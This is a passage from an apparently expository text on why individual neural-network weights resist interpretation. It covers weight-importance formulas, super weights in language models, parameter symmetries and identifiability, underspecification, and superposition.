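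Kingston and colleagues found a case in which a network's weights seemed inconsistent with its predictions. They generated a series of numbers in which each value depended on the values one, four and nine steps earlier, with coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus random noise. One network received only those three inputs and had no hidden units. A second received the previous 15 values and had two hidden units. Their typical errors were almost the same, 0.544 and 0.542, and their outputs nearly coincided when plotted. But by Olden's formula, the second network's most important inputs were the values 12 and 13 steps back, which scored about 3.5 each although neither was used to generate the data. The three values that were used scored between 0.87 and 1.34 in size.

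Kingston and colleagues concluded that the second network had learned the wrong relationship and that its low error had hidden this. But the formula leaves out the slopes of the hidden units, so it may not describe what the network computed. If the second network really multiplied the value 12 steps back by 3.5, its predictions in their plot should have looked very different from the first network's.

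The same researchers did obtain readable weights, but only by simplifying the network. They shuffled the target values many times, retrained the network on each shuffled set, and kept only inputs and hidden units whose scores on the real data stood out from those on the shuffled data. After several rounds of pruning, the three correct inputs remained, with weights of 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56, close to the true coefficients. By then the procedure had removed every hidden unit, so the network was very close to a linear regression.

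Training the same network again from different random starting weights can also change how these methods rank the inputs. Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa (2021), in *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights*, compared rankings across training runs. Garson's and Olden's formulas were fairly stable on artificial data and considerably less so on real data. The rankings change because training reaches combinations of weights that differ in more than the order of the hidden units. Reordering alone would leave the rankings unchanged, because both formulas sum over all hidden units. De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, had already proposed a procedure for coping with this instability. The guide to an R package for these methods on CRAN, the R software archive, warns users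 not to compare Olden's values between models.

Scientists still use both formulas. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* uses Garson's to decide which of two electrical currents matters more for measuring a pollutant. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses Olden's to rank genes by their importance for blood pressure, while acknowledging that no such method is a gold standard. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) offers an alternative that does not examine the weights. It replaces the values of one input variable at a time with random ones and measures how much the predictions worsen.

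### A weight that a language model cannot do without

A model with billions of weights usually still works after losing any single one, as one would expect if weights work only in combination. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception in Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. Setting one particular weight to zero made the model produce gibberish.

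The damage shows up clearly in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1 | 5.7 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1 | 1,211 |
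| Without the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2 | 6.1 |

Some of those 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't explain its importance. Yu and colleagues found similar weights in other models, usually no more than three per model and never more than six. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether people can describe what single weights do, and found very few describable weights in dense models. Their paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, cites the work of Yu and colleagues as a rare exception to the rule that the individual weights of dense models are not interpretable.

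To see what a super weight does, one needs a little of the structure of a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and repeatedly adds to it. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. In the feed-forward blocks of Llama, each hidden unit $i$ has two sets of incoming weights, $g_i$ and $u_i$. It multiplies their two results together, and a further weight $d_{ki}$ carries the product to entry $k$ of the token's list. Super weights are among the $d_{ki}$ in the early layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, show that for the tokens concerned the contribution is approximately

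$$d_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h)$$

where $h$ is the token's list after rescaling and the dots stand for weighted sums. Even a super weight is therefore only one factor in a product. Its effect on the entry is zero if either weighted sum is zero, and it is enormous only because the many weights in $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in nearly the same direction and both respond strongly to the same kind of input.

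The result is a massive activation, a number in a token's list hundreds or thousands of times larger than its neighbours. It persists through most of the network until late blocks add a number of about the same size and the opposite sign. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight of Llama-7B, average accuracy fell to 35%. Restoring the massive activation by hand raised it to about 50%, which recovered 42% of the loss, so the super weight must also affect accuracy in other ways.

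Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced the chain of events further in Llama-2-7B. Hidden unit 7890 in an early layer drives entry 2533 of the token's list, and the weight connecting them is the one Yu and colleagues list as the model's super weight. The unit responds to the first token of a text, even when the tokens are random. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention output isn't an average over several tokens, and the numbers in that output vary more than those for later tokens. After the unit fires, the first token becomes an attention sink, which receives a large share of later tokens' attention regardless of its meaning. When Li and colleagues stopped a later token from attending to anything before it, that token also became a sink.

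So a token's position and the averaging that comes with it trigger massive activations, whatever the text means. According to Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, these activations let the network rescale all its other numbers. Sun and colleagues describe them as implicit parameters because they barely change from one text to the next. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which massive activations did not form when designers gave the attention blocks explicit bias parameters to learn.

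Not every model depends on super weights to this degree. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the locations that Yu and colleagues had published. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. They found no effect in five other models, but there they removed the largest weights without looking for the ones that cause massive activations. Yu and colleagues had already shown that large weights are mostly dispensable, so this result is little evidence about whether those models have super weights. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, looked for massive activations in models that send each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. Removing the candidate weights made only one of those models incoherent.

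Subramanian and colleagues also tried to teach OLMo-1B a multiple-choice test by training only its most important weights. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64%. They conclude that a weight's importance does not make it trainable in isolation, since the rest of the network depends on its current value. This evidence is less direct than it seems, because they again selected the weights by size, and at most a handful of the thousands they trained can be super weights in the original sense. The result is still consistent with the idea that weights work only at values coordinated with the others.

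### Importance without a counterpart

The best case for the super weight having a counterpart in language involves stopwords, common words such as "the" that carry little meaning. The intact Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4% after the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is". Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues found the same tendency across 500 prompts and several models, and describe super weights as suppressing stopwords. The super weight might then stand for a fact about English, such as how often meaningful words follow a given context.

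But a language model that has lost most of its information about the context has to rely mainly on how common each word is, and stopwords are the most common words. We would expect many kinds of severe damage to shift its predictions towards them, so the shift doesn't show that the weight is specifically about stopwords. Experiments with other designs also count against that interpretation. Sun and colleagues changed how their models rescale each token's list and could suppress massive activations without making the models worse at predicting text. If the activations represented some fact about English, the redesigned models would need to represent it elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that the activations solve a problem in the standard design that the redesigned models don't have.

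A number can be indispensable to a calculation without describing its subject. Suppose a program stores the distance to the Moon in kilometres and multiplies it by 1,000 before applying Newton's law, because the value of $G$ it uses requires metres. Setting either the 1,000 or $G$ to zero would make every prediction fail. But $G$ represents the strength of gravitation, while the 1,000 is needed only because the programmer chose to store the distance in kilometres instead of metres.

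## Why many different sets of weights give the same predictions

The programmer in that example could have stored the distance in metres and left out the factor of 1,000, and every prediction would have stayed the same. A neural network allows choices like this at every hidden unit, so very different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. Other sets of weights compute different functions that fit the data equally well. Good predictions therefore do not show that there is one right set of weights, or that training has found it.

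### Changes that leave the function the same

A parameter symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves a network's output the same for every possible input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list the symmetries of the common types of network. The simplest comes from the order of the units. A network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and a single output computes

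$$\hat y = c + \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\, f(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the list of weights into unit $j$, $b_j$ is its bias, $v_j$ is the weight from the unit to the output and $c$ is the output's bias. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so one can swap two units, together with all their weights, without changing the function. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible orders. The grades network has two hidden layers of 31 units each, which makes $(31!)^2$, or about $7 \times 10^{67}$, equivalent arrangements. The weight in row 3 and column 2 of $W_1$, which served as an example earlier, could just as well have ended up in any of the other 30 rows.

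With ReLU units one can also change the sizes of the weights. Doubling a positive number before or after a ReLU has the same effect, so for any positive $\lambda$

$$v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b) = \frac{v}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda w\cdot x+\lambda b)$$

A ReLU unit with one incoming weight of 2, an outgoing weight of 3 and no bias contributes $6x$ to the output when its input $x$ is positive and nothing otherwise. A unit with weights of 0.5 and 12 contributes the same, because the product of the two weights is still 6. The size of a single weight therefore means little, and a weight of 12 does not indicate a strong influence. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, describe a ReLU network by the products of the weights along its paths, which this kind of rescaling does not change.

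Some networks use the function tanh instead, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 with the property that $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. Here one can flip the signs of all the weights around a unit:

$$v\tanh(w\cdot x+b) = (-v)\tanh(-w\cdot x-b)$$

Each unit can flip independently of the others, so $n$ units allow $2^n$ combinations of signs for each of the $n!$ orders. Ten tanh units have $10! \times 2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings. Any non-zero weight of a unit is positive in half of the sign combinations and negative in the other half.

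The attention blocks of a transformer have a larger family of symmetries. To decide how much one token should draw on another, an attention head turns the list of numbers $x$ for the first token into a query $xW_Q$ and the list $y$ for the second into a key $yW_K$. The attention score is the dot product of the two, apart from a constant factor. For any invertible matrix $g$,

$$(xW_Q)(yW_K)^\top = (xW_Q\,g^{-1})(yW_K\,g^\top)^\top$$

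because $g^{-1}$ and $g$ cancel in the middle. For example, a query of (2, 1) and a key of (3, 4) give a score of 6 + 4 = 10. One choice of $g$ turns them into (2, 3) and (−1, 4), which give −2 + 12 = 10. Unlike a sign flip or a rescaling, this change mixes the entries of the query with one another, so an individual entry has no fixed identity. In a head whose queries have 64 entries, $g$ contains 4,096 numbers that one can choose almost freely. The choice is much narrower in the many recent language models that rotate queries and keys by angles depending on the tokens' positions, because $g$ must then be compatible with the rotations.

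### Recovering the weights from the function

If these were the only changes that preserve the function, someone who knew the function completely could work out the weights, apart from their order, scale or sign. Mathematicians call weights that can be recovered this way identifiable. For tanh networks, identifiability was largely settled in the 1990s. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, credit Charles Fefferman with proving that two deep tanh networks with the same function differ only in the order and signs of their units, provided their weights meet a few conditions, as nearly all weights do.

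The weights of ReLU networks are harder to recover. A ReLU network's function consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, and each kink lies where some unit switches on or off. For example, the function $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-4)$ is zero up to $x = 2$ and then rises with a slope of 6. Its graph shows the position of the kink, which is minus the bias divided by the incoming weight, and the change in slope, which is the product of the incoming and outgoing weights. Together they determine the unit except for its scale. Kinks from deeper layers bend where they cross those from earlier layers, and David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in 2020 how to use these bends to recover the weights of certain deep networks from their outputs alone.

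A kink does not show on which side of it the unit is active. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, turning a unit around normally changes the function by a straight line, which reveals the difference. But if one turns several units around, the lines can cancel. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with three units:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1)-6$$
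$$=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2+2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1)-10$$

Every weight into the hidden layer has the opposite sign in the second network, but the two networks give the same output for every input. Reordering and positive rescaling cannot turn one into the other. The outputs match only because the weights cancel exactly, and a slight change to one of those weights would make them differ. Ramakrishnan proves that such cases are exceptional for networks with one hidden layer, in the sense that arbitrarily close to any set of weights there is another whose only symmetries are reordering and rescaling.

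*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves the most general result for deep networks. If the input layer and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there is a whole region of weight settings in which the function determines the weights up to permutation and positive rescaling. The functions such a network can compute therefore have as many degrees of freedom as the network has parameters, minus one for each hidden unit. For the grades network that is 2,016 − 62 = 1,954. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) gave an earlier proof, which covered only networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. Ramakrishnan's three-unit network is also a counterexample to a lemma behind that proof. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem covers the same networks, provided they have at least two inputs, and rules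 out other equivalents among all possible settings.

The word "most" in the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper refers to architectures. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable region exists, but training may end outside it. They also construct regions where no unit is superfluous but the weights can still vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function.

Such hidden redundancy can arise in several ways. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Grigsby and colleagues describe less obvious cases, such as two units in neighbouring layers that are never active at the same time. The weight between them has no effect because at least one of them always outputs zero, and this usually remains true if the weight changes slightly. In their experiments with random starting weights, the estimated probability that a network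 had no hidden redundancy fell towards 0 as they added layers, and rose towards 1 as they increased the width of the layers and the number of inputs together. These estimates are for untrained networks, and training may raise or lower the probability.

Checking a network layer by layer does not always reveal redundancy. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) constructs networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not. In three-layer networks, one cause of redundancy is a kink in the first layer that never reaches the output because no unit in the second layer is active along it.

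Even identifiable weights can be practically impossible to recover if the function is known only approximately. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that some networks compute functions that are arbitrarily close to zero everywhere but require enormous weights. Two networks can therefore compute almost the same function with weights that are far apart, much as in the sloppy models of cell biology.

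### Are symmetries just a choice of units?

A physicist might consider this ambiguity harmless because it resembles a choice of units. The Earth's mass is a different number in kilograms than in pounds, but it is the same mass. Rescaling a ReLU unit similarly changes the scale of its activation, and the outgoing weights convert it back. Researchers could also remove the ambiguity by agreeing on a standard form. For example, they could rescale every hidden unit until the squares of its incoming weights add up to one, and then sort the units in each layer by their biases. Nearly all settings related by reordering and rescaling would then become the same list of numbers. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the abstract version of this step, in which researchers treat all equivalent settings as a single point in a smaller space.

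This objection is correct in that the symmetries alone do not show that weights lack counterparts, because a unique standard form exists whenever the weights are identifiable. But even a number that the function determines uniquely does not have to stand for anything in the phenomenon.

Consider a ball that rolls down a slope and covers a distance of $t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds. For the first two seconds, a network with two ReLU units can approximate this as

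$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$$

This is exact at 0, 1 and 2 seconds and wrong by at most 0.25 metres in between. The function determines the weights and biases up to reordering and rescaling, so every equivalent set of weights produces the kink at one second, even though nothing happens to the ball then. A more accurate network with three units could have its kinks at 0, 2/3 and 4/3 seconds, and those would be just as unique. The position of a kink depends on how many straight pieces the designer allowed to approximate a smooth curve.

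Physicists can measure the mass of the Earth by several independent methods, whether they express it in kilograms or pounds. There is no independent way to measure the time of the kink, because it is a property of the approximation. Some kinks do have a counterpart. For example, a network that predicts income tax might have a kink exactly where a higher rate begins, and a researcher could look up the law to confirm that the rate changes there. The tax code would then be the evidence for the counterpart, and the proof that the weights are unique would add nothing to it.

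Bona-Pellissier and colleagues state in their abstract that recoverable parameters guarantee that one can interpret the features inside a network, but in the paper itself they argue only that an interpretation is more meaningful if the parameters are unique. The ball supports only the second, weaker claim. An interpretation of a weight is doubtful if an equivalent network has a different weight in its place, so uniqueness removes one obstacle to interpretation.

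By their theorem, if another network of the same shape generated the data, and the weights meet certain conditions, then any network that predicts the data perfectly must have the generating network's weights, apart from order and scale. Each weight would then correspond to a number in the process that produced the data. Researchers can generate data this way in a simulation, but real students' grades do not come from such a network.

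### Data determine less than the function does

Most identifiability theorems assume that one knows the function on a continuous range of inputs, but a data set gives its values at only a limited number of points. The grades network has 2,016 parameters and makes one prediction for each of the 395 students in the file. One can therefore change the parameters slightly in at least 1,621 independent directions and leave all the predictions the same, to a first approximation. Rescaling accounts for no more than 62 of these directions. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) provides tests, based on the rank of a matrix, for whether a given sample rules out all such changes near a particular set of weights.

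Many different sets of weights can give the same predictions even on a large sample. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits, then looked for weight changes that preserve its ten outputs on 10,000 of the training images. Those 100,000 output values outnumber the network's parameters, of which there are about 67,000, so the data could in principle have determined every parameter. But once the network had become accurate, the weights of the second and third hidden layers could change along between 16% and 64% of their dimensions without affecting any of those outputs, as long as the changes were too small to switch a unit on or off.

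Most of this freedom comes from units that are active on only some of the images. The incoming weights of such a unit matter only for those images, so one can change them in any way that makes no difference there. In a network with 64 units per layer, Lanzillotta and Hofmann could typically move the weights about 300 times as far in these directions as in arbitrary ones before the outputs changed noticeably. They found no exact freedom of this kind with GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, but an approximate version was about as large.

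Unlike the exact symmetries, these changes can alter the network's predictions for new images. Rewriting the resulting networks in a standard form would not give them the same weights, because they may compute different functions that agree on the data.

### Equally accurate networks with different functions

A classic small task shows how such functions can differ. The network receives two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and it must output 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and otherwise 0. Programmers call this operation XOR. Two ReLU units are enough, and there is more than one way to use them:

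$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$
$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

| Inputs | Network based on the difference | Network based on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Both networks perform the task perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Reordering or rescaling the units cannot turn a unit that responds to the difference of the inputs into one that responds to their sum. Training produces such alternatives. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions, which fell into two families with different functions.

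In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave this problem the name underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ in ways that matter in use. One of their examples was the standard model of an epidemic, which has no neural network in it. At the start of an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the rate

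$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the number of people an infected person infects per day and $D$ is the duration of the infection in days. With $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 5$ the rate is 0.2 per day, and with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ it is also 0.2. Early case counts cannot distinguish the two, but in the first case about 80% of the population eventually catches the disease, and in the second about 94%.

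An epidemiologist can resolve this by measuring how long patients stay infectious, which is what $D$ stands for. D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks, where no such measurement is available. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. These networks were small by current standards, and a wider range of training images would have ruled out some of the differences. But the argument applies to networks of any size, as long as the test data don't rule out all but one function.

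### Matching the units of separate networks

To compare two separately trained networks, one must first match up their units, whose order is arbitrary. For example, two networks might both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ but have their units in opposite orders. Averaging them weight by weight gives both units an incoming weight of $(1-1)/2 = 0$, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If the second network's units are swapped before averaging, the result is identical to the first network.

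Researchers use reordering to test real networks. An algorithm searches for the order of the second network's units that makes its weights or activations most similar to the first's. The researchers then check whether networks on the straight line between the two still predict well. Han and colleagues trace the approach to work from 2022 and 2023, including Git Re-Basin, a set of algorithms that made the matching practical. They report that Theus and colleagues extended it to transformers in 2025. According to their survey, separately trained networks lie in the same region of low error once the order of their units is taken into account.

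*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) states this more carefully, as a conjecture that experiments have confirmed in many settings. It also describes separate runs as often learning essentially the same set of features in a layer and differing mainly in which unit carries which feature. If so, much of the apparent disagreement between seeds comes from the order of the units. But a successful average is indirect evidence for this. It shows that the two networks are compatible on the test data, but not how many units have a close partner or whether the networks agree on unusual inputs such as the pixelated photographs.

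One could also try to prevent the ambiguity by making the units different from the start. In one method that Bürgin and colleagues analyse, the designer fixes some of the weights at random values before training and uses the same values in every run. The units then differ permanently, so reordering them is no longer an exact symmetry. One unit might need much larger weights than its neighbour to compute a given feature. Since training tends to favour small weights, the feature should end up in the same unit each time, and one could average the networks without matching them first.

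This does not always work, because real inputs are very repetitive. A unit that cannot receive a certain pixel may be able to work out that pixel's value from the surrounding ones, and so do the same job as a unit that receives it directly. Bürgin and colleagues conclude that networks can have large families of nearly equivalent solutions even when the design has removed the exact symmetries. Where the method works, it gives a feature a fixed position in the network, which makes networks easier to compare.

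### Comparing activations instead of weights

Many researchers compare activations instead of weights. They present the same inputs to two networks, or to a network and a person in a brain scanner, and ask whether inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. They usually make a table whose entry for each pair of inputs is the dot product of the two lists of hidden activations. Reordering the units doesn't change this table, but Theiss and colleagues show that the other symmetries can change it drastically.

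Suppose a hidden layer has two ReLU units. On inputs A, B and C, the first unit's activations are 1, 1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 1 and 1. The dot product of the activations for A and B is 1, as is that for B and C, so by this measure B is equally similar to A and C. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it raises the dot product for A and B to 100, while that for B and C stays at 1.

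For networks with one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues prove that the symmetries they study affect the activations only by scaling units, duplicating them or adding new ones. A new unit can leave the output unchanged if its outgoing weights are zero or if other new units cancel its contribution, but it still adds activations to the layer. Layers with more units have more room for such additions.

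Suppose someone correlates a table of similarities from brain recordings with the corresponding table from a ReLU network. If the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of input variables, as it easily is with images, then for almost any choice of inputs, the network's function can also be computed by networks whose correlation with the brain data is arbitrarily close to 1, and by others whose correlation is arbitrarily close to −1. For 20 images, 189 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough. Networks that compute entirely different functions can reach the same extremes. A similarity score, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether two systems perform the same computation.

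Networks built to match or contradict someone's brain data are possible, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce them. Theiss and colleagues also show that the ambiguity can be removed by considering only the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases among those with the same function. For the unit with weights of 2 and 3, the sum is 13, and for the equivalent weights of 0.5 and 12 it is about 144. The minimum is 12, when both weights are $\sqrt 6$, or about 2.45. Under certain mathematical conditions, all the networks with the smallest sum have the same table of similarities, however many units they have. Each feature then counts in proportion to its contribution to the function.

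Engineers often add a penalty on large weights during training, which pushes networks toward this minimum. The closer training comes to the minimum, the more researchers can trust a comparison of activations, so they would have to check how close each network has come. The proof also covers only networks with one hidden layer. The minimum makes activations comparable between networks that compute the same function, but networks trained with different seeds may have learned different functions.

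## How training packs several features into the same weights

A weight may match nothing in the world because training often uses the same weight for several unrelated features. If a weight affects how the network handles both French text and chemical names, it has no single counterpart, even if each feature does. This problem remains even when a researcher has chosen one trained network and written its weights in a standard form, so that there are no equivalent sets to choose between.

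### Units that respond to unrelated things

A network could represent features most simply by having one unit for each, which neuroscientists call a local code. A network that sorts photographs could have one unit for wheels and another for dog snouts. The weight from the wheel unit to the output "car" would then measure how strongly wheels indicate a car. In a distributed representation, a feature corresponds instead to a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

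According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), researchers use the term "distributed" for two different things. For example, sixteen pictures might each show one of four shapes in one of four colours. A local code needs sixteen units, one for each picture, such as the red triangle. Another code uses four units for the shapes and four for the colours, so each picture activates two units. This code is distributed, but every unit still has a clear meaning. A more compressed code, also called distributed, numbers the pictures from 0000 to 1111 in binary and uses one unit for each of the four digits. If the numbering is arbitrary, each unit is active for eight pictures that may have nothing in common. The compressed code also fails when two pictures appear together, since 0011 and 0101 combine into 0111, the code of another picture.

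A training technique called dropout encourages networks to spread each feature over several units. At each step, the software switches off a random selection of units, often half of them, in which case it doubles the activations of the rest to compensate. Suppose a later unit should receive a 1 whenever a photograph contains a wheel. If a single unit carries this signal, the later unit receives either 2 or 0, and the squared error is always 1. If $k$ units each contribute $1/k$, the average is still 1, but the expected squared error falls to $1/k$. Because dropout favours this redundancy and the number of units is limited, a unit that helps to carry one feature will often have to help carry others. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because developers train many large language models without it, and researchers have found units that respond to several features in those too.

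Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says the most famous example is a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Any weight leading out of this unit multiplies evidence of cats and evidence of cars by the same number. The weight therefore can't represent how strongly a cat's face indicates a cat, and later layers need other units to tell the two apart. Language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata recounts that when researchers at the AI company Anthropic rated the units of a small language model for interpretability in 2023, the median unit scored 0 out of 14.

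### Two features in one number

The leading explanation for such units has been superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a very small network, which receives a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, compresses it into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, and tries to recover the original values:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

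Each feature has its own column of $W$, which the network uses both to encode the feature in $h$ and to read it back out. In the artificial training data, each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Such features are called sparse. Many features of real data are also sparse. For example, very few sentences mention any particular person.

With two features and one number, the network could keep the first feature and ignore the second. It could also use the weights 1 and −1, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$ and

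$$x_1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, the network correctly outputs 0.8 and 0. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8, and sharing would gain nothing. If the features have values of 0.8 and 0.5, then $h$ is 0.3, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong by 0.5. This error is called interference.

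Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often interference occurs. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose the features are independent and equally important. The expected squared error with sharing is $p^2/3$. If the network keeps one feature and always outputs the average value of the other, the error is $p/3 - p^2/4$.

| Probability that a feature is active | Error if both features share the number | Error if the network keeps only one |
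|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.016 |

Sharing weights between two features causes an error only when both are active, which has probability $p^2$, whereas ignoring a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active. Sharing is better when $p$ is below 4/7, and for features active 5% of the time it reduces the error by a factor of about 19.

Gradient descent finds such arrangements without being programmed to. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress 20 features into five numbers. When every feature was always active, the networks stored only the five most important ones. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs with opposite signs, like the weights 1 and −1 above. When a network compressed five equally important features into two numbers, the five columns of $W$ formed a regular pentagon.

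The pentagon shows what interference costs. If the columns have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the five readings before the bias and the ReLU are

$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31$$

The ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the two false positives, but it would lower the correct reading to 0.69. The trained networks used a slight negative bias and made the columns longer to compensate.

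Networks can also compute with features that overlap. Computing the exact absolute value of a number takes two ReLU units, as in the body-temperature example, so 40 units are enough for 20 numbers. When Elhage and colleagues trained 40 units on 100 sparse features, the network handled more than 40 of them, and many units became polysemantic. Such a unit often had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Real language models contain similar units, which have a clear meaning at their strongest activations and a mixture of meanings at weaker ones.

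A penalty on the size of the activations removed superposition from the toy networks but raised their error. Overlapping features can therefore be the most accurate solution for a network of limited size, at least when the data consist of many sparse features. The researchers built that condition into their data, and they say it is unclear how much of what they found carries over to real networks.

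### Connections between overlapping features

The pentagon network has ten weights in $W$, and their individual values are arbitrary. Rotating all five columns by the same angle changes the weights but not the output for any input. The rotation also leaves the product $W^\top W$ unchanged. This product is a table of 25 virtual weights, which give the effect of each feature on the reading of each other feature. In general, multiplying the weight matrices between two interpretable units gives the virtual weight between them.

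To reproduce its input perfectly, the network would need virtual weights of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. But the 25 virtual weights depend on only ten numbers, and five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another. In the pentagon, ten of the unwanted virtual weights are about 0.31 and the other ten about −0.81. They are interference weights, which exist only because the features overlap. Someone who read the weight of 0.31 literally would conclude that the first feature makes the second more likely, although the two are independent in the data.

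So the connections are in superposition as well as the features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, give an example of one weight that serves two features. Suppose a network must double each of two features that are stored in a single number, $h = x_1 - x_2$. It can multiply $h$ by 2 and read the results as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2h)$. The single weight of 2 doubles both features, even if they are unrelated. Changing the weight to 3 in order to triple one feature would also triple the other, which should still be doubled.

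Interference weights may also make a network easier to fool. Because each feature's reading depends slightly on many other features, an attacker can make tiny changes to all of them that add up to a large error. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition developed in their toy networks. They hesitate to explain attacks on real networks this way, since there are good explanations that don't involve superposition.

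Olah and colleagues showed how arbitrary interference weights can be by training two copies of the toy network from different seeds. Each copy learned to compress 100 features into 20 numbers, with each feature active 2% of the time. Its 2,000 weights in $W$ produce 10,000 virtual weights, of which 100 connect a feature to itself and are useful. The researchers could compare the copies without first matching up their units, because every virtual weight connects features they had defined. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other, so the weight between two features might be positive in one copy and negative in the other. Longer training made the useful weights agree perfectly, but the interference weights still disagreed.

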